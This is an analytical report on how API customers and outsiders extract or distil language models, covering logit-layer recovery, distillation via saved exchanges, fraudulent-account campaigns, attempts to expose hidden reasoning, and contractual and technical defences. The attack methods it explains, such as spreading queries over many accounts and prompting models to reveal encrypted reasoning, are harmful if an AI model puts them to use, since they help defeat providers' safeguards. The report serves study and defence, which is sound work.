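# Contracts and inference logs as controls on model extraction by API customers

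## Model extraction through an API, and the parties involved

Model extraction is the systematic querying of an AI model to copy its behaviour or recover its internal values. Companies that run large language models commonly sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's answer. With enough of those answers, a rival can train a second model that behaves much like the first. Industrial spies once had to break into a company's network to take its technology, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) points out that ordinary API access is enough to attempt a copy of a model sold as a service.

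A business that has built a product on someone else's model is well placed to extract that model. It has a valid account, pays its bills and has an ordinary reason to send many queries. To guard against such a customer, the company selling access relies largely on a contract that forbids extraction and a request log that can help show it happened.

### One request and the parties that handle it

The provider is the company that runs a language model and sells access to it. The deployer is a business customer that builds the provider's model into its own product or internal system, such as a software firm that sells a bookkeeping assistant to small businesses. (The EU AI Act gives "deployer" a somewhat different meaning.) A bookkeeper who types a question into the assistant is an end user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this kind of division as common in generative AI, where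 different organisations often train a model, host it and build applications on it.

The bookkeeper asks how much of a laptop's price a client can deduct if 70 per cent of its use is for work. The deployer's server receives the question with the bookkeeper's login. It adds standing instructions about tone and scope, and perhaps some of the client's records, then sends everything to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the deployer's account. The provider's system checks the key, runs the model, counts the tokens (the word fragments it charges for) and returns the answer. The deployer's software displays the answer to the bookkeeper.

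| Party | What it sees | What it typically stores |
|---|---|---|
| End user | The question and the answer on the screen | Whatever the person saves or copies |
| Deployer | The end user's identity, the question, the added instructions and the full answer | Often the whole exchange, for customer support and quality checks |
| Provider | The assembled prompt, the answer and the deployer's account, but seldom the end user's name | Billing and technical data; prompts and answers for a limited time or not at all |
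| Reseller or proxy, where there is one | Everything that passes through it | Whatever it chooses, within any contract that binds it |

The inference log is the provider's record of these requests. It may hold the text of prompts and answers, or only metadata such as the account, the time and the number of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, a page of its developer documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and the prevention of harm. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI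 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. A deployer can therefore hold years of complete exchanges while the provider, which would have to prove any misuse, holds only the last month's text or none.

A reseller or proxy passes other people's requests to the model, with or without the provider's permission. It can make hundreds of unrelated businesses look to the provider like a single customer by sending all their requests through one account, or make one business look like hundreds by spreading its requests over many accounts.

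### Copying behaviour and recovering internal values

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in an architecture. Someone who extracts it may want those numbers or only a model that gives similar answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls seeking similar answers "functionality extraction" and seeking the weights or architecture "component extraction". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes copying a model's general abilities from copying a chosen skill. For example, a rival of the bookkeeping firm would want the model's ability to answer tax questions and could ignore its unrelated abilities.

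NIST defines the goal of model extraction as obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term for gathering information with which to train a new model. A contract that adopted NIST's definition might not cover a competitor who copies a model's behaviour without learning any of its weights.

Internal values can nonetheless leak through an ordinary API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. For each prompt *p*, a model computes a hidden state *g(p)*, a list of *h* numbers, and multiplies it by the last layer's matrix **W** to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. Since *h* is much smaller than *l* (4,096 against 32,000 in one version of the LLaMA model), the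 lists of scores for different prompts all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. An attacker with enough scores can therefore work out *h*, and also **W** up to a linear transformation. At the time, some APIs returned token probabilities and let customers adjust individual scores, which was enough to reconstruct the scores the method needed.

Carlini and colleagues found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the hidden size, and estimated that extracting the full last-layer matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. OpenAI had approved the extraction of its models' last-layer parameters, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The last layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers note that older techniques for recovering whole networks do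 not scale to production language models.

There are also theoretical limits on extraction, but they only partly protect a provider. NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy, which agrees with the original on every valid input, is computationally prohibitive to obtain. Carlini and colleagues call this standard fidelity and contrast it with accuracy, which can be enough for a commercial rival and only requires the copy to match the original's performance in some domain.

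The provider also has different remedies against the two aims. It can withdraw token probabilities, which are an optional extra, as OpenAI and Google partly did. But it cannot withhold answers from a paying customer without ending the service, so contracts and logs matter most against the copying of behaviour.

### How answers become training data

The usual way to copy a model's behaviour is distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. The method has legitimate uses. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Google sells distillation as a cloud service but forbids unauthorised distillation of its Gemini models.

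*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes extraction from distillation by "intent and legitimacy". Permission is easier to check than intent, which is hard to observe from outside, but definitions of permission also differ. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within a company or under the permissive licence of an open-source model. This definition leaves out customers whose provider has agreed to the training, although that arrangement is lawful.

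Return to the bookkeeping firm, and suppose that it has saved 300,000 questions with the provider's answers. It obtains an openly available model to serve as the student and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. One example is the laptop question, paired with the teacher's reply that the client can deduct 70 per cent of the price, followed by the reason. Before training, the student might give the token "70" a probability of only 0.2 at that point in the reply. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that this probability rises, and does the same for each following token. In symbols, for a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it reduces

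−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Repeated over the whole collection, the procedure passes on the teacher's tax knowledge along with its layout, its habits of explanation and its mistakes.

Some methods train the student to reproduce the text less literally. *JudgeStealer* describes one called LoRD, which uses the teacher's answer as a guide rather than simply maximising the likelihood of its exact wording. Explanations can also be more useful to a copier than bare answers. The Frontier Model Forum identifies chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its conclusion, as a prime target, and says companies typically obscure the full text of those steps from users. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it can use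 for training.

In the imagined case, the provider has received nothing unusual. Real bookkeepers asked the questions, and the deployer kept the exchanges, as many software firms do. The forbidden act was the fine-tuning, which took place on the deployer's own machines. If the deployer finds gaps in its collection and starts sending invented questions to fill them, its traffic no longer reflects its product alone, and the log may contain evidence of extraction.

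### Three kinds of access

This kind of copying requires only *query access*, which NIST's glossary defines as the ability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations. How the copier obtained that access does not affect the student model, but it greatly affects what a contract or a log can do.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, has separate entries for the various routes. It groups techniques (attackers' methods) under tactics (their goals). The entry "Extract AI Model" describes an adversary who queries a model repeatedly, collects the answers into a dataset and trains a separate model offline. MITRE files this under exfiltration through an inference API and links it to intellectual property theft. It rates the technique's maturity as "Realized", the highest rating, above "Feasible"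 and "Demonstrated".

**Honestly obtained access.** A company signs up in its own name, describes its business truthfully and pays. The corresponding ATLAS entry uses the phrase "legitimate access to the inference API". Another entry covers people who reach a model indirectly through a product built on it, as end users do. A customer of the bookkeeping assistant could also harvest answers, and the provider would see them under the deployer's account. When the deployer itself does the copying, it is bound by the contract and identifiable from the log, so the dispute is about what it did with the answers.

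**Valid access obtained by false statements.** The customer has a working, paid account but gave a false name, location or purpose when applying for it. MITRE lists account creation as a separate technique. This category includes the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, which ran through fraudulent accounts and proxy services. The provider has a contract on paper, but the party named in it may not exist, so the provider must first establish attribution by showing which person or organisation was behind the accounts.

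Someone may extract a model using an API key stolen from a customer. ATLAS treats credential theft as a tactic and notes that legitimate credentials can make intruders harder to detect. The thief hasn't agreed to the provider's contract, and the log records the requests under the victim's account. Ordinary computer security and criminal law are more useful here than a contract clause about competing models.

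Contracts and logs work best when customers obtained access honestly, though such access can be hard to distinguish from access obtained through false statements. A deployer may give its real name but conceal a plan to train a competing model. Another may form that plan only after two years of legitimate use, having made no false statements. The two deployers' requests could look identical.

### What a contract and a log can do

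The *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, covers these attacks in an entry titled *Model Extraction*. It rates their difficulty "Low-Moderate" and their consequence "High", citing lost intellectual property, revenue and competitive advantage. According to the entry, the attacks are relatively easy where there are no safeguards such as access controls or query limits. Those safeguards do little to stop a deployer, because it already has access and a successful product needs a generous query limit.

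RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a companion page on models in live use, recommends regular monitoring and auditing of interactions with the model, mainly because of unauthorised access, suspicious inputs and misconfiguration. It mentions extraction under a different control, the periodic security assessment. Neither RAND's entry on extraction nor MITRE's mentions a contract. As security catalogues, both describe a technique and its harm, but they leave out that a deployer, unlike other attackers, has made a contractual promise.

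Many providers prohibit distillation in their terms of service, as Kiribuchi and colleagues observe, and a breach can give the provider grounds to close an account or sue. Inference logs provide evidence of which account sent which requests, and when. Each control is weak without the other, because a provider with no log may only suspect a breach, and one with no contractual prohibition may have logged only permitted use.

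Neither a contract nor an inference log stops the model from answering a request. The contract plays no part in processing the request, and the log only records it. The provider could in principle refuse queries that look like extraction, but a single query rarely does. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that the known attacks on language models all need many individually plausible queries, so a signal too weak to notice in one request may accumulate over many. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst. An honest customer might send that prompt, but it suggests extraction when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

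Monitoring traffic as it arrives can shorten the delay, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports recognising one large extraction attempt in real time. However, NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Zero data retention makes detection harder still because earlier prompts are not kept for comparison. OpenAI states that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction individually, and in August 2026 it previewed a replacement designed to find patterns across several interactions. Even early detection comes after the customer has received some answers. Closing the account prevents further answers, but the customer still has the earlier ones.

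## Why customers with valid access pose a higher extraction risk

A deployer and an outsider can get the same answer from a model by asking the same question, but they differ in how many questions they can send before the provider becomes suspicious, how useful those questions are as training material, and how much they pay for the answers. The deployer has the advantage on nearly all of these points. An outsider here is anyone who reaches the model without an honest account, such as a company in a country the provider does not serve, or a rival using false names or a stolen key. It is less clear whether deployers exploit their advantage, because most of the extraction campaigns made public so far involved outsiders.

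### Questions from real users

Copying a model by fine-tuning another on its answers requires good prompts, which are scarce. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo language models at Ai2, estimates that datasets for this kind of fine-tuning contain about one million prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that "getting the prompts is often the hardest part".

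The bookkeeping firm gets its prompts free from its users. Their questions come in roughly the same proportions as those the student model will later receive, with the abbreviations, missing details and confused follow-ups of real bookkeepers. An outsider has to write such questions, buy them or generate them with another model, and has little way of knowing which tax questions are common and which are rare.

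The firm can also tell many good answers from bad ones. If a bookkeeper corrects a figure or repeats a question, the firm can find that in its records and leave the exchange out of the training set. Its knowledge of the field also helps it decide what to copy. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) note in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that copying a model's general abilities typically takes far more answers than copying one skill, because the prompts have to span many domains. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of a commercial competitor that targets a model tuned for financial analysis to build a derivative product. A rival accounting company without access to the model would know the field just as well, but it wouldn't have the stream of real questions and corrections.

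### Heavy traffic with an ordinary explanation

Diao and colleagues argue that someone trying to copy a model quickly cannot use a single account, because the high query rate would make it fairly easy to spot and restrict. The copier therefore spreads its queries over hundreds of accounts and makes each look like an ordinary user. This assumes that ordinary users send few queries. A deployer with thousands of users sends a great many, and the provider expects this and may well have raised the account's limits to allow for growth.

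The defence that Diao and colleagues propose is aimed at copiers who spread queries across many accounts, and it does nothing against a customer who sends them all from one. Suppose a copier controls *K* accounts and sends *T* queries from each. A student model usually does worse on new cases than on the answers it trained on, and with ordinary random sampling the upper bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). In the simplest version of the defence, which ignores differences between prompts, the provider uses the same random seed for every account's first request, another for every account's second, and so on. Extra accounts then collect only duplicates, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. For 1,000 accounts with 1,000 queries each, the bound becomes √1,000, or about 32, times larger. For a deployer that sends a million queries from one account, *K* = 1 and the two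 expressions are equal, because the defence is designed to leave the answers to any single account statistically unchanged.

Acting on suspicion also does more damage when the suspect is a real business. A provider loses little by suspending a week-old account on weak evidence, but wrongly suspending a deployer takes down a product that thousands of people use and probably loses the provider a customer. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to access. Easy access is worth most to deployers.

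Having several routes to the model adds less to the deployer's advantage, because outsiders have used several routes too and lack only an innocent explanation for doing so. A business may buy the same model from its provider, from a cloud platform and through an aggregator (a service that offers many companies' models through one interface), either to compare prices or to keep its product running when one route fails. Each seller then sees only part of the traffic. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe firms that used all three routes and switched automatically when one blocked them. According to the agencies, aggregators also automatically obscure information about users.

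### What a million exchanges cost

API providers usually charge separately for tokens in the prompt and tokens in the answer. For *N* exchanges with *a* prompt tokens and *b* answer tokens each, at prices of *p* and *q* dollars per million tokens, the bill is

*N* (*ap* + *bq*) / 1,000,000.

Suppose a customer in one million exchanges sends prompts of 1,000 tokens and receives answers of 4,000 tokens. At assumed prices of 2 dollars per million prompt tokens and 10 dollars per million answer tokens, the prompts cost 2,000 dollars and the answers 40,000. Each additional dollar per million answer tokens adds 4,000 dollars. Actual prices vary by model and change often.

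Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data for distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at around 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million answer tokens, 4 billion would cost 40,000 dollars. Tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools produce longer exchanges. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If those were all answer tokens, a million exchanges would cost 100,000 to 250,000 dollars at the same price.

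The bookkeeping firm would bear most of this cost anyway, because it has to buy the answers to serve its customers, whose subscriptions pay for them. Its only extra spending would be on storage, training and any invented questions it sends to fill gaps. An honest outsider would pay the full amount for answers it has no other use for, though a dishonest one may pay less. Some campaigns have used stolen payment cards, and the US agencies describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

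Request limits separate outsiders from established customers more sharply than money does. Suppose a provider allows a new account 500 requests a day and an established business 50,000. One million exchanges would take the new account 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the business 20 days. An outsider with 100 new accounts could match the business's rate only by running every account at its limit, which is itself suspicious.

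Actual campaigns have made far fewer requests per account. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. The letter accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. At that rate, collecting a million exchanges in 20 days would take nearly 2,000 accounts, each with an identity, a payment method and a network address that did not link it to the others, whereas the deployer needs only one account, in its own name.

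### Outputs that reveal more than the answer

The research history of extraction is largely a history of extra information in API responses. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the cloud services of the time, which sold predictions from small statistical models. Along with a prediction such as "will repay the loan", these services returned a confidence value. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, that value is

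1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)),

where **x** is a list of *d* input numbers, **w** the list of their weights and β a constant. Anyone who knows the input and the confidence value can turn this into a linear equation with *d* + 1 unknowns. About *d* + 1 answers are therefore enough to calculate the whole model.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this idea on Amazon's service and a related method for decision trees on BigML's. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They obtained fully equivalent copies of two Amazon models with 650 and 1,485 queries, and of two BigML models with 1,150 and 4,013. The fastest attack took 70 seconds and the slowest 35 minutes. At BigML's minimum query rates at the time, which varied by subscription, the largest attack would have cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars. Even with the confidence values withheld, the researchers could copy several kinds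 of model with more than 99 per cent agreement, though this took up to 100 times as many queries.

BigML saw no threat and announced no change to its service. In *Hype or Reality?*, a reply posted on its blog by atakancetinsoy (2016), the company pointed out that its customers could already download their own models and that none was charging others for predictions. For a customer who did want to sell predictions from a secret model, BigML suggested a higher price per prediction, a more complex model and the deterrent of intellectual property law. It also said it could "easily detect and throttle" a systematic search of the possible inputs. Higher prices and throttling work poorly against a deployer, because the higher price also applies to every honest query and bookkeepers' questions do not look like a systematic search.

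Tramèr and colleagues also identified a financial motive for extraction. If training and extracting a model costs less than paying for each query, a customer can copy the model to stop paying. This motive applies particularly to deployers, because outsiders pay no bill and a deployer's bill grows as its product succeeds. Each month, the deployer also has more answers it can use to train a replacement.

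By 2024 the models were far larger, but extra outputs still revealed internal values. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models with an attack that depended on token probabilities and adjustable scores. It took fewer than 20 million queries and cost 4 dollars for the smaller model, ada, and took fewer than 40 million queries and cost 12 dollars for babbage. Learning only the hidden size of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo took fewer than 40 million queries each and cost 200 and 800 dollars. They estimated that recovering the full last layer of those two versions would take fewer than 400 million queries each and cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. At 50,000 requests a day, the limit assumed above for an established business, 400 million queries would take almost 22 years. A student could afford these costs, so the obstacle was the number of requests, and the customers with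 the largest allowances could send the most.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in ways similar to those Carlini and colleagues suggest. One suggestion is to forbid requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. The researchers also say a provider might hesitate to remove score adjustment altogether, because developers use it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to a fixed set of permitted answers.

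Today the most valuable extra output is the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that Claude's full reasoning is encrypted, but that copiers commonly try to expose it by editing earlier parts of the conversation. With its Fable 5.1 model, the company stopped new API accounts from making such edits. Older accounts apparently kept the ability, which honest developers also use. An outsider who opens a new account can't make these edits, and one who works through somebody else's product sees only what that product displays.

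### The campaigns made public in 2026

In the joint advisory, published in September 2026, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies of large-scale extraction: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around providers' geographic restrictions and make requests hard to trace.

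Anthropic's September report gives more detail on individual campaigns. The figures in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with those it accuses. The company says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the June letter.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Where the prompts came from |
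|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Software engineering and other long tasks, with an added instruction to write out the reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in the network that relayed requests | Partly its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | Partly its own customers' requests |
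| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Largely reasoning already taken from Claude, sent back for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Its own customers' saved sessions |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the one in the June letter, though the two periods overlap by only about five weeks. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account, compared with the average of 26 in the letter.

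Three of these companies used their own users' prompts. Moonshot sells access to a model called Kimi. Anthropic found that, over one ten-day period, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed the answers to people who believed they were using Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through other companies' coding tools.

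Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, MiMo, but kept the sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi made MiMo free for a trial period partly to attract developers' requests, because most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. The relayed and replayed requests contained names, email addresses and company data, and the people concerned had probably never agreed to have this information sent to Anthropic.

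Google's case was smaller and involved different suspects. It identified one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google attributed the extraction attempts it saw during 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, and saw no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed groups it tracks. It didn't name the companies or say how they got their accounts, so some of them may have been ordinary customers.

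This record is weak evidence on the claim about deployers. Fraudulent accounts and proxy services appear throughout Anthropic's cases, as they did in the campaigns it disclosed in February. The companies behind them used these methods because they could not get, or did not want, accounts in their own names. Their conduct does support part of the argument, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi already had a supply of real questions, as a deployer does, and used thousands of false accounts because they lacked a legitimate one.

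The closest thing to a public case against deployers involves SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, whose training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The conversations came from intermediaries, such as third-party applications and routing services, that had logged their users' exchanges and sold them. Anthropic does not report whether those applications had valid accounts. But any deployer with a large store of exchanges has something the provider's rivals would pay for, even if the deployer never trains a model itself. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company and, Anthropic concludes, used it to harvest users' exchanges with American models.

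Some evidence also suggests that ordinary companies distil without permission and do little to hide it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert quotes a trial in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another and, when pressed, answered "Partly". Lambert believes that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. He recalls only one prominent case, before the recent action against Chinese companies, of a provider restricting corporate accounts for distillation. Because enforcement is so rare, we can infer little about how often paying customers distil from the shortage of public cases against them. Providers also have reasons to publicise fraud campaigns from abroad but settle disputes with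 clients privately.

However, a known deployer has far more to lose than someone using a false account, because the provider can identify it, sue it and cut off the model its product runs on. Most deployers sell bookkeeping or customer service and have no wish to become AI developers. Nobody has shown that deployers are more inclined than outsiders to copy a model. The risk is higher because a deployer that did decide to copy one could do so faster, at lower cost and with less chance of being noticed.

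### How much extraction helps the copier

How serious that risk is depends on what a copier gains, and the American agencies and several independent researchers disagree about that. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also consider DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained through distillation.

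Responding to Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects, Lambert argued that large-scale extraction does not necessarily have a large effect. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much, but took the 16 million or so from Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At his assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but did not regard it as a crucial factor in what these companies can do. Other models' answers can be hard to use, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student worse. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Peter Wildeford likewise calls the size of the effect "unclear and disputed", although he treats the campaigns as a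 real threat.

Lambert's main technical reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and having those attempts scored. Answers from another company's model cannot replace the model's own attempts. Distillation can give the student model a good start, especially in a field new to its developers, but that start matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. His later piece adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have sometimes had better results with a smaller teacher, and openly available models may be easier to distil from.

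The two sides disagree about Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have influenced it much. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. It mentions a single distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model.

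The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they came out in August and September of that year. Neither can have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written, the list is poor evidence that distillation produced the original R1.

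Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two. From what it calls patchy evidence, it estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the computing disadvantage many Chinese developers face. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. On this evidence, extraction looks like a substantial shortcut for a company that can already train good models, but the agencies' published reasoning does not support a word as strong as "core".

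This dispute is about companies trying to match the best general-purpose models in the world. A deployer that wants to replace its provider needs much less, and Epoch AI expects far larger savings for a copier interested only in narrow abilities. A student model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.8 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, close to DeepSeek-R1's 97.3. On a broader test of graduate-level science, the student scored only 49.1 per cent, against 71.5 for DeepSeek-R1. A bookkeeping firm could accept a model that is weak at physics if it answered tax questions almost as well as the one the firm now pays for.

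## What the contract forbids and which technical limit each clause supports

The bookkeeping firm accepted its provider's contract when it opened an account, probably by clicking a button. That contract determines what the firm may do with its 300,000 saved answers beyond showing them to customers. Because the wording differs between providers, training a small sorting tool on the answers may comply with one provider's terms and breach another's.

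### The documents and who can change them

A deployer usually agrees to several documents at once. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate its *Usage Policy*, a policy on supported countries and a set of terms for particular services. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates the commercial terms to 17 June 2025 and the usage policy to 12 November 2026. The broader ban on training is in the usage policy, so a customer who read only the commercial terms would miss it.

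Some subsidiary documents also override the main agreement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* prevail over its commercial terms for the services they cover. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over a customer's main agreement, which for many businesses is OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025.

Large customers can negotiate, but their contracts rarely become public. Two agreements on a US government purchasing schedule, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic, repeat the standard restrictions on competing models almost word for word. However, Anthropic can tailor use restrictions in some government contracts to the customer's public mission and legal powers. Its standard terms also allow individual exceptions, because they bar training a competing model "except as expressly approved by Anthropic".

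### Training on answers and competing with the provider

Section D.4 of Anthropic's commercial terms forbids customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service", and lists training competing AI models as an example. OpenAI's restriction is narrower. Customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services. Google's restriction for Gemini also concerns competing models. xAI's enterprise terms are closer to Anthropic's and bar customers from helping to develop any product "similar to or competitive with" an xAI service.

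The broad version can apply to a company that has never trained a model. If Anthropic launched a bookkeeping assistant, a customer's own bookkeeping assistant would arguably become a competing product, although the same terms expressly permit customers to build products on Claude.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. It names "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples. An archived version mentioned only scraping, but covered "prompts and results". The current ban covers only outputs, so it doesn't stop the bookkeeping firm from training a model on its users' questions.

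Both companies also let customers own the answers they receive, but the restrictions still apply. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, transfers its rights in the answers "subject to Customer's compliance", so it could argue that a customer in breach never acquired those rights.

No technical control reaches the fine-tuning itself, so the provider can only make the answers less useful as training data before it sends them.

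### Reverse engineering and withheld reasoning

A ban on reverse engineering applies more clearly to attempts to recover a model's internal values than to copying its behaviour. Anthropic's terms also cover copying, because they forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services. OpenAI's earlier business terms banned "model extraction or stealing attacks", but listed them among attempts to discover source code or underlying components. A customer who copied a model by collecting ordinary answers could have argued that they never tried to discover either.

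The matching technical control is to withhold the outputs that copiers value most. Providers withheld token probabilities in 2024 and now mainly withhold the model's reasoning. Anthropic trained student models on material from Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives scores of 80.4 per cent for students that had the full reasoning and 71.8 per cent for those that had only summaries. Withholding the reasoning therefore lowered the score by about nine points, but the students trained on summaries were still capable.

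Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates, from early evidence, that the data harvested by distillers fell by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens. It does not measure copying of ordinary answers, so it has little bearing on a bookkeeping firm that saves what its users see.

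许 describes three layers of defence:

- **Access to reasoning.** The block on editing earlier parts of a conversation applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026, and covers Opus 5.5 as well as Fable 5.1. Older models cannot read the newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request to Sonnet 5.5 can use the reasoning it produced.
- **Classifiers.** Two stages of automated screening block attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request that Claude translate its earlier thoughts into another language. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.
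- **Penalties for persistence.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. It acknowledges giving up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic. Honest customers are affected too. Some developers had to rewrite their software, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a legitimate request can be blocked and still billed.

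OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises its results. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The API now discards the reasoning that follows any message a customer edits, and classifiers check whether what the model sends to outside software tools contains reasoning.

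O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Seeing that sign matters more to a firm whose software can delete files or move money than to one that answers tax questions.

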